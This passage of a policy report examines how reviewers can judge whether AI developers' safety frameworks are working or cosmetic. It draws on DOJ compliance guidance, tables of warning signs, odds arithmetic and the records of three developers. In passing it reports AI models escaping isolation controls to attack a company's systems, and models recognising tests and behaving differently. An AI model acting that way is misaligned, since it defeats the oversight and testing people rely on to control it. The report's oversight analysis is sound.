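This standard is demanding for a frontier developer. After the attack on Hugging Face, an investigator would need to know what each of several hundred agents did, what staff had told them to do, and whether anyone received an alert. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) also quotes the new guidance's warning that written instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves show that a programme is effective.

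The Department's questions are a limited test of safety frameworks. They concern violations of law, and a developer that ignores its own framework has not necessarily committed a federal crime. The Department chose the topics because prosecutors had often found them relevant. That experience is useful, but it does not show that companies with good answers commit fewer offences.

Prosecutors with full access can also reach a disputed conclusion. After a Morgan Stanley executive bribed a Chinese official, the Justice Department declined to charge the bank and praised its compliance programme as rigorous. Haugh thinks the programme was incoherent, and cites employees who recalled very little anti-bribery work before the government investigated. His source was a news story presenting the executive's side, so it does not settle the matter.

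The public sometimes sees internal records, usually after something has gone wrong. California's lawsuit may bring some of OpenAI's records into court. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate technology companies, including AI developers. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that there will be many subpoenas. But companies can contest subpoenas, and a congressional committee may be more interested in an embarrassing email than in a routine test log.

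### Eight signs and their innocent explanations

The table lists eight signs that a reviewer could look for at an AI developer. In the table, a "working system" is one whose findings affect what the company does.

| Sign | Working system | Cosmetic system | Innocent explanation | How cheaply a company can fake a good result | Whether the public can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report lacks a required risk classification | Every classification appears, or the report explains its absence | Gaps appear where the answer would be awkward | A drafting mistake, or the same rating under another name | Very cheaply, by typing in a rating | Yes |
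| The company reinterprets a rule after a model meets the threshold | It corrects a bad rule openly, before the rule applies | It finds a narrower meaning when the rule would first cost something | The rule was badly worded | Cheaply, by narrowing the rule earlier | The wording and dates, but not the motive |
| The company has separate documents for regulators and for operations | Both contain the same duties, and staff use both | The strict promises are in the document that nobody can enforce | Different laws require different formats | Cheaply for the text, expensively for what staff do | Only the text |
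| Results cluster just under thresholds | Results fall on both sides | Results fall mostly on the convenient side | The company improved each model until it passed | Cheaply, by reporting a lower figure | Only if the company publishes scores and numerical limits |
| The company's results differ from outsiders' | Differences are small and go both ways | The company's results are usually more reassuring | The testers used different versions or methods | Expensively if outsiders choose the test, cheaply if the company does | Sometimes |
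| Someone discovers a failure | Usually the company's own staff or monitoring | Usually a victim, journalist or regulator | The failure was new, or outsiders had better tools | At moderate cost, by hiding failures or logging trivial ones | Mostly for large failures |
| The framework leads to a costly decision | A finding occasionally delays or restricts a profitable model | Findings never get in the way | No model has been dangerous enough, or the company fixed problems early | Expensively for a real delay, cheaply for relabelling an ordinary one | The delay, but rarely the reason |
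| Staff record objections and who overruled them | Some objections are serious, and some succeed | Approvals are unanimous, or the objections are trivial | Staff agreed, or settled disputes in conversation | Cheaply for mild objections, expensively for ones that change a decision | Almost never |

Skewed figures were strong evidence in Gujarat and in the studies of banks because the researchers had hundreds or thousands of figures to examine. Frontier developers publish very few. Suppose five developers each report a score against a limit of 50 percent, and an honest score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 60 percent. One honest score in twenty would then fall in the last percentage point below the limit, so a single score of 49.5 would be weak evidence. Three or more such scores out of five would occur by chance only about once in 860 cases.

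Even then, the companies might have improved their models until they passed, which is the purpose of a limit. An outsider could check by running the same kind of test with new questions. A model that had really improved would keep its score, but one that had passed through luck or training on the test would probably do worse.

A count of the failures that a company found itself is easy to misread because nobody knows how many it missed. A second search can help estimate that number. Suppose the company has logged 40 incidents in its agents' activity. An independent reviewer searches the same activity and finds 20 incidents, 10 of which are already in the log. The company caught half of the incidents the reviewer found, which suggests that there were roughly 80 in total.

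This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If both the company and the reviewer find the obvious incidents and miss the subtle ones, the true total is higher. But a company cannot improve its result by padding the log. Five hundred trivial entries would make the log look thorough, but the monitoring would still have caught only 10 of the reviewer's 20 incidents.

If a company has two frameworks, a reviewer needs to know which one its staff use. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask whether a company tracks how often employees look up its policies. A reviewer of an AI developer could check whether its testers opened the framework written for regulators in the month before a release. If they didn't, they may still have followed its steps, because an internal manual could contain the same ones. The reviewer would then have to compare the manual with the framework.

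An overruled safety objection suggests decoupling when the record leaves out the reasons, who made the decision, or what the company would do if the objector turned out to be right. Overruling alone is not a bad sign, because a safety team that wins every argument may be raising only the objections it expects to win.

### How much one sign should change an estimate

The signs differ greatly in how much they reveal. Suppose a reader considers a developer's system equally likely to be working or cosmetic, so the odds that it works are 1 to 1. Each sign the reader observes multiplies these odds by the chance of seeing it at a company with a working system, divided by the chance of seeing it at a company with a cosmetic one.

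The chances in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI developers.

| What the reader sees | Chance if the system works | Chance if it is cosmetic | Odds multiplied by | Running probability of a working system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete framework | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51 percent |
| A costly hold on a release | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 86 percent |
| A missing required classification | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 56 percent |

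A complete compliance framework is weak evidence about whether an AI developer is decoupling, because nearly every company would have one. According to Haugh, the car maker Volkswagen had a compliance programme that observers called comprehensive, and more than 185,000 of its employees received compliance training in 2014. During the same period, its engineers were installing software that cheated emissions tests, eventually in more than eleven million cars.

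The hold multiplies the odds by six, and the missing classification divides them by five. With all three signs, the odds that the system works are about 1.27 to 1, or a 56 percent chance. A reader who knew only about the framework and the hold would have been fairly confident in the company, while one who knew only about the framework and the missing classification would have put the chance at 17 percent.

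The absence of a hold is much weaker evidence than its presence. In this example, 70 percent of working systems and 95 percent of cosmetic ones produce no hold, so seeing none lowers the chance that a system works only from 50 to 42 percent. Five releases without a hold would lower it to 18 percent, if each were an independent test of the company.

But the main weakness of the method is that the releases probably would not be separate tests. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent once the reader knows whether the system is working or cosmetic, and at a real company the same event, person or budget often affects several signs.

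Suppose the hold came just after the company's models had attacked another firm. Most companies would then be under pressure to stop, including those with cosmetic systems. If the chance of a hold were 0.60 for a company with a working system and 0.40 for one with a cosmetic system, the hold would multiply the odds that the system works by only 1.5, and the final probability would be 24 percent.

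Whether a company omits the classification may also depend on the hold. A cosmetic company that has gone to the expense of delaying a product for appearances is unlikely to leave an obvious gap in its paperwork. If such a company omits the classification only 15 percent of the time, and a working one 10 percent of the time, the gap is probably a mistake and the final probability would be 81 percent. The same three facts can therefore support an estimate of 24, 56 or 81 percent, depending on how the reader thinks they are connected.

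Repeated omissions cause a similar problem. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had left risk tiers out of its reports on three releases. Multiplying the odds by 0.2 for each omission would reduce an even chance to less than 1 percent. But all three omissions may stem from a single decision by one lawyer that the company did not have to publish tiers.

The example also includes only two kinds of company, but a system can be partly cosmetic, or sincere but ineffective. A costly delay to a release is evidence that a system is not cosmetic, but a sincere company with poor tests might delay a harmless model and release a dangerous one.

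The arithmetic is still useful for comparing signs and finding why two people disagree. If one thinks a company whose compliance is cosmetic would almost never delay a release, and the other thinks it would do so after any scandal, they can check what companies have done after scandals, which is more useful than arguing about whether a developer is trustworthy.

### The public record of three developers

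The next table applies the signs to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "Not established" means the evidence is missing. It does not count for or against the company, which may have done the right thing without any outsider documenting it.

| Sign | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing classification | No loss-of-control tier for GPT-6 Astra, though the promise to publish one was unclear | Opus 5.5's card gives findings on both weapons thresholds; other risks not established | Not established |
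| Reinterpreted rule | Said that a safeguard rule did not cover GPT-5.3-Codex, in the same document that rated the model High | Reworded its CB-2 threshold before publishing its finding on Mythos 5; influence of early results not established | Said that its limit on lying did not cover a coding model that had exceeded it |
| Separate documents | Yes; which one staff use is not established | Yes; which one staff use is not established | Not established |
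| Results just under a threshold | Not established | One borderline case, with AI speeding up research by "not yet" a factor of 2 | One score of 49 percent against a limit of 50 |
| Differing outside results | METR agreed that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical for self-improvement, relying partly on OpenAI's figures | METR agreed that risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold | Not established |
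| Who discovered failures | Hugging Face, by California's account, in the July attack; for most other incidents not established | The company disclosed its models' break-ins; who noticed them first is not established | Not established |
| Costly decision | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, but within days of a wider pause | Paused risky training environments, which its policy did not require | Not established |
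| Recorded dissent | Not established | Not established | Not established |

OpenAI and Anthropic have far more entries than xAI, partly because outsiders have examined them more closely. California has subpoenaed OpenAI's records, and outside researchers have worked inside both companies. xAI's two entries came from people comparing its published rules with its published scores. A reader who ranked the companies by counting bad signs would put xAI above OpenAI, in effect rewarding it for receiving less scrutiny.

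Among the unfavourable entries, the rules that OpenAI and xAI reinterpreted are the strongest evidence, because in each case the original wording is public and a particular model made the dispute pressing. Anthropic's change of wording is weaker evidence because it came before the company published its finding.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is the strongest favourable evidence, but it is one of the hardest pieces to interpret because the company's controls had just failed again. Governments can also cause restrictions. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary that disclaims any connection with OpenAI's views, says the US administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears. It adds that OpenAI appeared to have limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. An observer who saw only these restrictions might have credited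 the companies' safety frameworks.

A company's account of its own failure is also evidence. Prosecutors look for an honest analysis of which controls failed and why. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledges that its models got round controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. This account is more candid than one that blames an unforeseeable accident.

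According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has also asked the state to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, where OpenAI's own controls failed in July. Asking for a stricter law takes little effort, and the law would bind OpenAI's competitors as well. OpenAI would provide better evidence by installing such monitoring before the law required it and having an outside team confirm that it worked.

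The blank bottom row is the most important gap. No public document shows how often safety staff at these companies have objected to a release, or how often they have won. David Robinson's essay and the dismissals of three researchers show that people at OpenAI disagreed, but not what happened when someone tried to stop a launch.

### When companies learn what reviewers look for

A company that knows these signs can produce the favourable ones without changing its work. Economists often call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become worse once people use it as a target. The Department of Justice has some experience of the problem, having published versions of its guidance on corporate compliance since February 2017 (*Criminal Division Announces Publication of Guidance on Evaluating Corporate Compliance Programs*).

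Companies and their advisers study that guidance closely. The Volkov Law Group's *DOJ Updates Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* says it has "talismanic significance". Ethisphere's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, a guide for compliance teams, advises on how to turn the updated guidance "to your advantage" and compares what large companies are doing. Haugh argues that companies hire former prosecutors to design programmes that will keep the government out and forget to ask how the programmes affect employees.

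A sincere company would read the same guides, and a published list may prompt it to fix something it had overlooked, so none of this proves that the programmes are cosmetic. But an outsider learns less from seeing a feature when sincere and insincere companies both have it.

The White House Accord may soon make the presence of an outside auditor a weaker sign that an AI company's safety system works. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company promised to have its own safety monitoring team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Suppose that before the Accord, 60 percent of companies with working systems and 20 percent of those with cosmetic ones would have hired such an auditor. The auditor's presence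 would then have tripled the odds that a company's system worked. If the Accord raises those figures to 98 and 95 percent, the auditor's presence will barely change the odds. The auditors might still find serious problems, so outsiders should pay attention to what they examine and report.

Signs that consist only of text are the easiest for a company to remove. If regulators start checking for missing classifications, a company can fill them in in an afternoon. It can also make its two frameworks match, and narrow an inconvenient rule a year before any model reaches it. Publishing scores just under a limit is risky once people look for clustering, so a dishonest company would choose a lower score or stop giving numbers. Regulators should still require these things, because a classification gives outsiders a claim to test, but they should not treat compliance as evidence that the system works.

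A costly safety delay is harder to fake, because a company whose product is ready loses real revenue by waiting. If a new model would earn $50 million a week, delaying it for four weeks costs $200 million. But if the model has a software fault that will take four weeks to repair anyway, the company could announce a safety delay and lose nothing extra. A reviewer would therefore want to know whether the model had passed its other release checks on the day of the decision. Rewarding delays could also hurt honest companies. A developer that finds problems early and changes its training may never need to stop a release at the last minute, and it shouldn't have to stage a delay to prove that it is careful.

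Results from outside testers also remain informative, provided that the company does not choose the tests or know them in advance. Volkswagen designed software to pass official emissions tests, and a developer could likewise train a model to do well on a known set of questions. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently without anyone having planned it. Testers can make this harder by using realistic tasks and changing them often, but may not be able to prevent it.

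The overlap between a company's incident log and an outside reviewer's findings is hard to game for a similar reason. The company doesn't know which incidents the reviewer will find, so the practical way to score well is to catch more incidents. It could still cheat by deleting records before the reviewer arrives, which is one reason to check what records a developer keeps and for how long, as prosecutors will now do for companies that use AI.

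Records of dissent can lose their value as evidence more easily. Managers may ask for a few polite objections to put in the file if reviewers reward them, and lawyers may advise staff to argue by telephone if courts use the records against the company. Prosecutors already ask about disappearing messages, and a reviewer of an AI developer would need to do the same. The best evidence would be ordinary messages that staff sent before a decision, when they had no reason to expect outsiders to read them. OpenAI's agreement with its embedded evaluators excludes its internal Slack messages, which presumably include many such conversations.

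Reviewers could also publish the standard that every decision must meet but keep secret which decisions they will examine. They could choose these at random, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated a random fifth of the readings. Suppose a developer makes 60 safety decisions in a year and prepares an impressive file for the ten most prominent. If the company picks five cases for review, all five will come from those ten, but if the reviewer picks five at random, the chance of that is about one in 22,000.

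The sample can be kept secret without making the rules unpredictable, because an honest developer needs to know what standard its decisions must meet, but not which five decisions a reviewer will read. Predictability matters to the Department of Justice, where a senior official said the new guidance should "provide predictability", even though the Department insists that its questions are "neither a checklist nor a formula". SB 53 does not provide for routine samples of this kind, so for now a developer would have to agree to them.
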